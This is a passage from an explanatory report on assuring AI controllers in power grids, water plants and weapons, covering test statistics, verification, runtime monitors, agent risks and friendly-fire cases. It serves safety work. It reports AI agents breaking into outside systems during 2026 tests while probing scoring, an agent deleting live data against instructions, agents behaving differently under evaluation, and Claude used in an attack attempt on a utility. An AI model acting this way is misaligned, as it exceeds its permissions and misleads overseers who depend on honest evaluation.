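| SIL 2 | 1 million hours | 3 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 34,000 years |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner | 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

The test times come from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester has to run the system until that chance drops to 5%:

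failure-free hours needed = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Testing 10,000 units at once would cut the test from 342,000 years to 34, but all 10,000 would have to run in real conditions before anyone knew whether they were safe. A single failure would lengthen the test by more than half. Retraining the model or changing the software would mean restarting the test, unless engineers could show that the change doesn't matter.

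*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a classic 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure of a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The calculation assumes that the tester learns only from the software's outputs, that the tests match real operating conditions, and that the failure rate is constant. A varying rate would require even more testing, and a learned system's rate probably does vary, because it depends on how closely conditions resemble the training data.

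Fixing bugs along the way doesn't make the method practical. Extrapolating from the first six bugs in one program, Butler and Finelli estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Slow controllers are a partial exception, because a computer can test their decisions faster than they would make them in service. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years is for software that makes ten decisions a second, such as an aircraft's flight controls. If a controller made one decision an hour and a computer could test each in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 32 years, or less if several computers shared the work. A controller that sets the coagulant dose at a water plant might be slow enough to test this way. But the tests would require realistic inputs and a reliable way to tell right answers from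 wrong ones, and a plant may have neither for rare emergencies.

Other specialists agree that testing has limits. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that claims of reliability are scientifically justified only at "relatively modest" levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also states that the method can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

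Regulators routinely approve conventional flight software, mainly by examining how engineers built it. Engineers can trace each requirement to particular lines of code, and each line to tests that run it. A neural network can't be traced this way, because no requirement corresponds to a particular one of its thousands or millions of numerical weights.

### What can a mathematical proof cover?

Formal verification uses a program to prove that a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range, not just a sample, or to find an input that violates the property.

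For example, a tiny network might have one input *x* between 0 and 4, two internal nodes, *a* = max(0, *x* − 1) and *b* = max(0, *x* − 3), and an output *a* − *b* that must never exceed 2.5. A quick estimate bounds each node separately. Since *a* is at most 3 and *b* is at least 0, it can only show that the output is at most 3, which is too loose to prove the limit holds. The verifier then splits the problem at *x* = 3. Below that point, *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 2, so the output is at most 2. Above it, the output is always (*x* − 1) − (*x* − 3) = 2. The limit therefore holds for every possible input, including those nobody tested.

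Nodes of this type, called ReLUs, are either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that an algorithm could avoid checking most of these combinations. The team tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, in which 45 small neural networks had replaced the large table of advice. Each network had 300 ReLUs. Its inputs were the speeds and positions of the drone and a nearby aircraft, and its output was either advice to turn or "clear of conflict".

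Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was close enough and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice. The networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified. But the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and the worst cases can become impractical to solve as networks grow.

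Researchers have held a yearly competition for verification tools since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, which still include the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs, but its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool can fully verify a network of that size. The competition also included two vision transformers, a more recent design, but the people who proposed them had to use shallow, narrow versions that classified only about 60% of the images correctly.

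One set of problems comes from power grids and uses neural networks, with up to 680,000 parameters, that predict how to run power stations at the lowest cost. The verifier checks whether small changes in demand could make a prediction break the limits on lines, generators or voltages by more than a set tolerance. A grid company could use a proof that this cannot happen, although the proof would cover only demand patterns close to the ones checked.

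A proof also covers only what someone can write as a formula. The rule "never report clear of conflict when the other aircraft is this close" is easy to write in terms of distances and angles, but nobody has a formula for which images contain a child, so "brake for a child at dusk" is much harder to specify. For photographs, verifiers usually prove something much narrower, such as that slightly changing the pixels of one particular picture doesn't change the AI's answer.

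A proof about the controller also doesn't cover the sensors or the aircraft. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software MCAS responded as designed to a false sensor reading. A correct proof that MCAS always pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was high would not have prevented the crashes.

### A monitor that can overrule the AI

With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to prove anything about the AI. A simple monitor checks each command, and a simple backup controller takes over if the command could lead to danger. Engineers then need strong evidence that the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers work, and all three can be small. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system to suit it. A short monitor program is much easier to design that way than a neural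 network.

The American F-16 fighter has had a similar monitor since 2014. Its software continually checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, at the last moment it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, several of whom had passed out. This monitor overrides a human, but it would work the same way with an AI at the controls.

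On a grid, suppose that a line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts (MW) and is carrying 850. An AI controls the output of a power station, which can change by 20 MW a minute. According to the monitor's model of the grid, half of any extra output flows over this line:

predicted flow = present flow + 0.5 × change in output

The monitor blocks any command with a predicted flow above 960 MW, which leaves 40 MW for errors. It would work as follows:

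1. The AI asks for 200 MW more. The predicted flow is 850 + 0.5 × 200 = 950 MW, so the command goes through.
2. After the station reaches its new output, the AI asks for another 100 MW. The prediction is now 1,000 MW, so the monitor blocks the command and switches to the backup.
3. The backup follows one written rule. It lowers the station's output by 20 MW a minute until the line carries 900 MW, and then holds it there.
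4. The AI gets control back once the flow has stayed at or below 900 MW for 15 minutes. Without the gap between 900 and 960, control could switch back and forth every few minutes.

Now suppose a crew has disconnected a parallel line, but the grid model still shows it in service. The remaining line then carries 90% of the station's extra output. The AI's first command would raise the flow on that line to 850 + 0.9 × 200 = 1,030 MW, and the monitor would approve the command because its prediction is still 950 MW.

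The monitor could still prevent an overload by measuring the flow as well as predicting it. After two minutes, the predicted flow is 870 MW but the measured flow is already 886 MW, a sign that the model is wrong. After about six minutes, the flow passes 960 MW and the backup takes over. This works only because the station changes its output slowly. A large battery can change its output by 200 MW in under a second, which would overload the line before the next measurement. This is another reason to limit how much a controller can change in one step, as RAND's simulations also suggested.

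An error like this occurred on 14 August 2003. For much of that afternoon, the organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid couldn't get a reliable picture of the grid from its model, partly because the model didn't show that a line in Ohio was out of service.

An error shared by the AI and its monitor also undermines the calculation that makes runtime assurance attractive. That calculation multiplies their failure rates, which is valid only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the AI issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those commands. Testers could check both numbers in months, and if the failures are unrelated, harm should occur once in 10 million hours, just within the range for SIL 3. But if 1% of the dangerous commands come from an outdated grid model that the monitor also uses, the monitor will miss them, and harm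 will occur about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

Butler and Finelli also object to running several versions of a program and taking a vote, because proving that the versions fail together rarely enough takes as long as testing the whole system. They cite an experiment in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, each processed a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Engineers therefore have to base the case for independence on the design, by giving the monitor its own sensors, data and, if possible, suppliers.

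### Protection that ignores the controller

A protection system, such as the pressure switch at the pumping station, goes further because it reacts only to the pressure, not to commands.

IEC 61508 grades equipment that rarely has to act by how likely it is to fail when it's needed. At SIL 2 the limit is one failure in 100 demands, and at SIL 3 one in 1,000. By the rule of three, a tester needs 300 or 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, which is feasible on a test bench. The risk to the public then depends on two numbers:

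harmful events a year = demands a year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the old controller let the pressure in the main reach the limit once a year. With a SIL 2 pressure switch, the main would burst about once a century. If a new AI controller saved energy but reached the limit ten times a year, the main would burst about once a decade, even with the same switch. A company that adds AI behind existing protection therefore has to count how often the protection acts and treat an increase as a warning, even if no harm has followed.

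Protection devices also leave some dangers uncovered. A pressure switch can't detect water with too little chlorine. In Spain, relays disconnected individual plants to protect them, which spread the blackout. A company has to list the ways its AI could cause harm and check that some independent device covers each one.

### Trial running and staged release

In a trial without control authority, the AI receives live data and chooses commands, but the commands go only to a log. Staff can see how it handles noisy sensors, missing data and routine problems, and compare its choices with what the existing controller did. The trial doesn't show how the system would have responded to the AI's commands. An AI in control also changes the conditions it works in, because it may run tanks lower or load lines more heavily than people do, and reach states that never occurred during the trial.

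Six months without a serious error is only about 4,400 hours of operation. By the rule of three, that record supports only the claim that serious errors happen no more than once every two months on average. If there were two storms in that time, it supports almost no claim about how the controller performs in storms.

Amii's pilot for the Drayton Valley plant was a useful step between a trial and real control. The software's decisions had physical effects, but the treated water went into the sewer, so nobody drank it. A grid company could similarly let an AI control one battery that is too small to overload anything.

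Staged release then limits how many people a mistake can affect. A water company with 100 pumping stations might put an AI in charge of one station for three months, ten stations for the next three, and then all of them. If nothing went wrong, it would have about 24,000 failure-free hours before the last stage. That record would still be statistically compatible with more than 100 failures a year across the 100 stations. Because the early stages are likely to miss rare faults, even though they catch common ones well, the company still needs the monitor and the pressure switches after the rollout.

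It also helps to decide in advance what would stop the rollout. Otherwise managers who have already paid for the software will be judging its first bad result. For the same reason, the old controller should stay installed and working.

### Where the standards stand

Aviation seems to have made the most progress on standards for learned systems, but much of the work is still in draft. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), sorts AI into four levels. Level 0 AI only gathers and analyses information, level 1 assists people, level 2 acts under their oversight, and level 3 operates with little or no chance for anyone to step in. EASA wants stronger evidence when the risk is higher or people rely more heavily on the AI. A software tool needs its own approval if people trust its output without a full, independent check, but may not need it otherwise.

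In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and level 3 AI, including operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

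EASA's documents mostly set out what a manufacturer has to show. Engineers also need an agreed way to show it, and a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the standard, ED-324, as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the committee expected to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

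For industry in general, the main document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that doesn't set requirements. It notes that established functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some forbid it. The report covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, as in the grid example. It warns that a model which keeps learning in use gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. A plant with such a model would have to freeze it between tests or rely entirely on its outer limits.

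A more formal series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. Its second part will give guidance on the same three uses, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains worked examples, and the comment period on a draft of it closed in April 2026. Until these documents are final, a water or grid company has to build its own safety argument and persuade its regulator or insurer to accept it.

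### Do the limits cancel out the benefit?

Some engineers would object that these limits remove the reason for using AI. The 40 MW margin in the grid example is capacity that customers have paid for and can't use. A monitor may also block a clever, safe command because its model is too simple to confirm that the command is safe. Worst of all, the monitor may hand control to a crude backup in an emergency, when a capable AI could help most.

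AI can provide much of its benefit without running equipment close to its safety limits. Drayton Valley's agent reportedly cut chemical costs while staying inside its operators' limits. A company can also measure how much its limits restrict the AI by logging every blocked command. One blocked command in 10,000 means the limits barely affect the AI's work. If the monitor blocks one in three, engineers should find out whether the limit is too tight or the AI is issuing dangerous commands. Engineers can also adjust limits as the evidence improves. For example, a sensor that measures a power line's temperature might justify cutting the safety margin from 40 MW to 10 MW.

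Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, holds that calling a system AI does not justify less control or understanding of it. The association considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses. That would rule out most large neural networks, including some that might save lives if a good monitor checked their outputs. EASA also refuses to lower safety expectations for AI, but it accepts that some applications reduce risks in ways that conventional methods can't.

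The objection is harder to answer where there is no good backup or nobody knows where the safe limit lies. A fixed limit on a line's load might cause a blackout that an AI could have prevented by briefly overloading the line. Engineers can handle some of these cases by checking in advance that the line can stand, say, a 10% overload for five minutes after a fault, and then allowing the AI to overload it by that much.

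## What changes when the system is a general-purpose AI agent?

A general-purpose AI agent can take actions its engineers never listed, which makes it more flexible than a trained controller and much harder to limit. The reinforcement-learning agent at Drayton Valley's water plant can change only one number, the coagulant dose. An agent built on a language model takes an instruction in ordinary language and works out which programs to use and in what order. In 2026, utilities appear to use such agents mostly for planning and office work. Some people in the industry say agents have also begun to run physical equipment, but their claims are hard to confirm.

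### How a language-model agent works

The agent works in a loop. The language model receives the instruction and a description of the tools it may use, such as a database, a simulator or an email account. It writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. The loop ends when the model treats the task as finished or when the loop reaches a limit. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, adds that some agents create further agents to handle parts of a task.

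Engineers express a trained controller's goal as a number, whereas an agent's goal is a sentence, which leaves things out. For example, the agencies say that an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. A trained controller can also exploit a badly chosen reward, but one that only sets a dose has few ways to do so.

A general-purpose agent also has far more possible actions. With 20 tools and a task of ten steps, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of tools, before counting the inputs the agent gives each tool. Engineers can't check them all, as they can the 512 ways to connect a ten-line substation. Formal verification doesn't solve this either, because nobody can write "prepare a sensible maintenance plan" as a formula.

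An agent may also act differently when it receives the same instruction twice. The agencies attribute this to randomness in the model, differences in the other text it has received, and changes in its surroundings. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that handles a task correctly 80% of the time still has a 33% chance of passing five tests in a row.

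The same flexibility could make an agent useful in an emergency. If a river flooded the pumping station, an agent that could read flood warnings and maintenance notes might work out that the sensors were unreliable.

### Where could an error enter a control-room task?

Suppose a grid operator tells an agent that a crew needs line 14 out of service from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. tomorrow, and asks for a switching plan that doesn't overload any other line. The work might go as follows:

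1. The agent interprets the request. It could choose the wrong line if two have similar names, or use the load a line can stand for a few minutes instead of the load it can carry all day.
2. It collects the grid model, the maintenance schedule and the demand forecast. The model may still show a line in service that another crew has disconnected. One of the documents could also contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction.
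3. It runs possible plans through a simulator. If the simulator stops with an error, the language model may make up a plausible result.
4. It picks a plan. It might keep every line below its limit by disconnecting a village, because the operator didn't rule that out.
5. It writes out the switching steps and could leave one out or put two in the wrong order.
6. The operator reads the plan and approves it. If the last 50 plans were good, the operator may not check this one carefully.
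7. If the agent has access to the controls, it sends the commands the next morning. Another line may have failed overnight, so a plan that was safe at the time of approval could now cause an overload.

The agent carries out six of these steps. If it gets each one right 99% of the time, and nothing catches its mistakes, about 6% of its plans will contain an error.

A separate program could reduce this risk by simulating the finished plan again, with fresh data, just before each command. That would probably catch a made-up result, an overload caused by a missing step, or a line that failed overnight. It would miss errors caused by an outdated grid model if both simulations used that model. It might also miss a plan to disconnect the wrong line, because doing so can be safe for the grid. The operator is more likely to notice that mistake, but only if the plan states clearly which line it disconnects.

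### What do utilities use agents for in 2026?

The best-documented example is at Duke Energy, a large American utility, where agents help with interconnection studies. In these studies, engineers simulate whether the grid can safely carry a new power station's output before the station connects. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing company, worked with Duke to develop the agents, which prepare the data and run the studies. Conventional simulation software still does the calculations, and engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions, according to T&D World.

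AWS says the agents cut Duke's data preparation from about two weeks to hours. This is a vendor's claim about speed, not accuracy. Two weeks is a small part of the wait, since American projects that began operating in 2025 had spent a median of more than five years in the connection process, T&D World reports, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. But engineers who spend less time preparing data could complete more studies, which matters when more than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage are waiting to connect.

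A mistake in an interconnection study can't cause an immediate blackout, and engineers usually have months to find it, but one they miss can last for years. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, some relays disconnected plants at voltages the plants were supposed to withstand. If an agent copied the required settings into a study instead of the real ones, the simulation would show a plant staying connected at a voltage that would trip it.

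Other products also focus on office and planning work. Amazon Web Services (2026) lists ready-made agents for maintenance, crew dispatch, grid modelling and rate cases, in which a utility asks its regulator to approve new prices. Slides by Duke Energy mention autonomous agents for real-time decisions, such as storm response, as a future direction.

The national laboratory PNNL is testing AI from AWS that could advise control-room staff during hurricanes, wildfires or attacks, though a person would still make the decision. The tests take place in the laboratory's operations centre, according to AZoM. Language models can invent facts, so the researchers are looking at "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines machine learning with explicit knowledge such as the physics of power flows.

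Todd Hay, a PNNL engineer, argues that control rooms need such tools because people can't keep up with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. People can't react that fast, but neither can a language model, which typically needs a second or more to answer. It could help an operator prepare for those changes or understand them afterwards.

### Do agents already run batteries, solar farms or mines?

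General-purpose AI agents may already control equipment in critical infrastructure, but the public evidence is thin. In *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, describes "some early deployments" of agents that make decisions in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining, but he doesn't name a site. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, but they don't identify any that control equipment.

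Lee deals with many industrial companies, so he may well know of real cases. But his company sells monitoring for industrial networks, and customers have more reason to buy it if AI is making those networks more complicated. A vendor could also use the word "agent" for software that contains no language model, such as the software that already decides when many grid batteries charge and discharge. To confirm a case, an outsider would need to know the site, the kind of software and which commands it can send without approval.

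Lee also raises the more ordinary risk that an AI supplier could go bankrupt or change its product. A utility that relies on the supplier's agent would then have to work without it at short notice. He advises companies to list the AI they depend on and stay able to operate without it.

### How reliable are agents compared with safety targets?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of task an agent can complete 50% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It also reports a shorter length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. In May 2026, METR put the 50% length for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the upper end of what its tests can measure reliably.

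An 80% success rate is impressive for software work, but it means the agent fails one task in five. SIL 1, the least strict safety grade, allows a continuously operating function at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. An agent running one-hour tasks back to back at that success rate would fail about once every five hours, which is 20,000 times the SIL 1 limit for dangerous failures.

That comparison is unfair to the agent, because METR counts every unfinished or incorrect task, while the safety grade covers only dangerous failures. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems, and their length is how long a person would take, not how long the agent runs. An agent does better on shorter tasks than on those at the edge of its ability.

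To compare the figures properly, a utility would need to know how many of the agent's failures are dangerous:

time between harmful failures = time between failures / (share that are dangerous × share that the safeguards miss)

If one failure in 1,000 is dangerous and there are no safeguards, the agent causes harm about once every 5,000 hours, still 20 times too often for SIL 1. A monitor that misses only 1% of dangerous commands would reduce that to once every 500,000 hours, which meets the target, but only if the agent and the monitor fail for unrelated reasons. Nobody appears to have published what share of a language-model agent's failures in a control room are dangerous.

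The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so measured success rates may not carry over to normal use.

### What does the May 2026 guidance advise?

The agencies' guidance on agents, published on 1 May 2026, is the first joint guidance on the subject from the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It describes five kinds of risk, and the table gives examples of them at a water company.

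| Risk | What it means | Example at a water company |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task requires | A maintenance-planning agent can also change pump settings, and so can anyone who takes over its account |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the agent up badly | The system checks the agent's permissions only at start-up, so it keeps its access after a job ends |
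| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended or unsafe way | Told to save electricity, it lets the water towers run low |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a demand figure, and another schedules the pumps around it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents contributed to a wrong dose, and their logs don't show where the error began |

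The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expanding their role gradually. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Until standards and testing methods improve, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

An agent's action is reversible if someone can undo it. A planner can delete a bad maintenance schedule before anyone uses it. An operator can undo a wrong pressure setting, but if the main will burst in 40 seconds, the operator has only that long to do so. Nobody can take back overdosed water that people have already drunk. A company therefore has to consider both whether each action can be reversed and for how long.

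Containment limits how far a mistake can spread. For example, a pump-scheduling agent could write to a drafts folder but have no connection to the controllers. Telling the agent not to touch the controllers is a much weaker safeguard. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a technology company whose agent deleted live data while trying to fix a problem, even though its instructions explicitly prohibited guessing and running destructive commands.

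The agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks and having agents validate each other's outputs, but this advice would need care in a control room. If both agents use the same language model, they may make the same mistake, as when the UK's backup flight-planning computer failed on the same flight plan as the main one. A simple program with its own data would probably be a better check on anything that affects equipment.

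The guidance also mainly covers office computer systems. For industrial equipment, it refers readers to the December 2025 principles, which advise against using language models for safety decisions.

### What do the 2026 test incidents imply?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' real systems without authorisation during security tests. METR, which investigated OpenAI's case, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic attributed its incidents to misconfigured tests.

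These incidents show that a barrier can fail even at an AI company that is testing what its agents can do. A utility probably has fewer specialists to check its barriers. A utility that assumes an agent in the office can't reach the pumps should test that assumption, including any route through a third program that both the agent and the pump controls can use. The incidents also show that an agent can go beyond its permitted task without anyone telling it to.

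These tests and disclosures don't show how often a maintenance-planning agent would do the same. The agents in the tests had hacking tasks and tools suited to them, and none of the disclosures appears to involve the control system of a power, water or transport company. The findings give a reason to restrict agents' access, but they are a weaker basis for predicting an accident rate.

### AI in the hands of attackers

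In early 2026, an unknown intruder used commercial AI models to attack a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder was already inside the utility's office network when Anthropic's Claude identified a system connected to the industrial equipment and tried to get into it. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls. Dragos concluded that the AI had added no new ability to attack industrial equipment but had reduced the time and expertise the intruder needed. Attackers have kept using AI since then, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that American agencies have called AI-generated malware aimed at industrial controllers an active threat.

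Two companies have tested what AI models could do in such attacks. In the consultancy Booz Allen's laboratory, modelled on a factory, models achieved all eight objectives they were set, and in one run they went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). People had to approve every action with a physical effect. The security company Frenos tested only planning, in simulations, and gave the models information about their targets. Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (2026) reports that three of the ten models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, and three other leading models in 18 to 32%. Frenos acknowledged that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models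 plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Neither company named its models, and both sell cyber security services, so independent tests would be valuable. Still, the results suggest that defenders will have less time to respond.

### Will AI shut down a country's infrastructure by 2028?

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its announcement contains no probability and doesn't explain how its analysts chose the date. Gartner also sells advice on this kind of risk. The forecast is therefore best read as an informed warning rather than an estimate.

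A small error could plausibly cause a major failure. Gartner analyst Wam Voster suggests that the next great failure could come from a flawed update or "a misplaced decimal", and conventional software at the Oldsmar water plant accepted a setting 110 times the normal one. Gartner's main example is a predictive model that misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions. That model needn't be a language-model agent, so the forecast is weak evidence on whether agents are more dangerous than other AI.

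It may also be hard to tell whether the prediction has come true. Gartner doesn't say how long a shutdown must last or how much of a country it must affect. Investigators might blame the engineer who configured the AI, as they have often blamed people and organisations for earlier software failures.

Gartner recommends testing changes on a detailed simulation of the system, making them easy to roll back, and giving authorised operators a way to override the AI. Simulation and rollback would help with many configuration errors. An override would help less in Gartner's example, because the AI could disconnect a region before anyone reached the switch. The override could still stop the AI from disconnecting the region again while staff restore power.

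## How does the problem change in weapons and policing?

In a power grid or a water plant, a death means that something has failed, but a weapon can kill someone while working as designed, so the error is hitting the wrong person. Police officers rarely set out to kill, but they carry guns, and a false alert can lead them to point them at someone who has done nothing wrong.

Weapons also have to work against people who want them to fail. Suppose an image classifier mistakes a tank for a lorry in one in 1,000 test pictures. An enemy who discovers which camouflage pattern causes the mistake can paint it on every tank, and the error rate could then approach 100%. The rule of three for failure-free tests assumes a constant failure rate, so it doesn't work when someone chooses the conditions to cause failures.

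There may be no safe state either. Holding fire protects an airliner that a crew has mistaken for an attacker, but it may get the crew killed if the object is a missile.

### Where speed already decides

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. With heights in metres, a ship's radar can first see it at about:

distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

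A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second covers it in 31. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used as a last defence on many American and allied ships, works at roughly 1.5 kilometres, which leaves between two and five seconds before impact.

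Once the crew switches the Phalanx to automatic, it searches for targets, picks one and fires without approval, following rules about speed and direction that engineers wrote. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a similar problem with ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile falling at 1.5 kilometres per second covers its last 100 kilometres in just over a minute. The crew can set Patriot to fire only with their approval or to fire automatically.

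### Patriot, 2003: the machine was wrong

Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion of Iraq, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. They also shot down a British and an American jet, killing three people. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two of these eleven shootdowns.

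The British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded radio query, had failed. The Patriot crew fired, believing they were defending themselves. The Register (2004) reported that Britain's defence ministry described the crew as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", and noted that they lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the jet.

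On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had tracked the jet as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A reporter who travelled with Patriot units told CBS News that their screens showed incoming missiles that didn't exist, and sometimes labelled American aircraft as missiles.

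A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2003 and 2004. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust it. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With some 60 batteries tracking aircraft, there were potentially millions of chances to misidentify a friendly one, so even a one-in-a-million error was likely. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

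Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an army briefing found that Patriot operators had become less skilled at following other air traffic because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles. The weakness in telling friend from foe was also "not exactly a surprise" to the task force, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

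### The Vincennes, 1988: the crew was wrong

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected correct data, which the crew misread. The table compares the data with the crew's reading of it. Its sources are the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* and, for the transponder, an unofficial account, Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

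| | What the equipment recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing | Descending, perhaps to attack |
| Speed | Slow, like an airliner | As fast as a fighter |
| Transponder | A code that civilian aircraft use | A code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The investigators blamed this partly on stress, but the displays also made altitude hard to follow. The captain's large screens didn't show it, so he had to read it as a number on a small panel, which didn't show whether the number was rising or falling. The navy promised to change the displays and test operators psychologically, and it disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

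More human control might have saved the two jets in Iraq, but the Vincennes crew had full control and still shot down an airliner. A simple program with no control over the missiles could have compared successive altitudes and shown the crew that the aircraft was climbing.

### AI that picks targets, and drones that lose their signal

Militaries have used learned systems mainly to sort images and other intelligence into lists of possible targets, which people then approve. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on a revised US targeting doctrine that discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the same article, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

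Human approval may mean little if it is quick. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this, saying it used such software only to cross-check intelligence. If the officers are right, the people approving strikes sometimes had almost no time to find a mistake.

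The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three projects didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, and officials from four said their system's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so these gaps may close.

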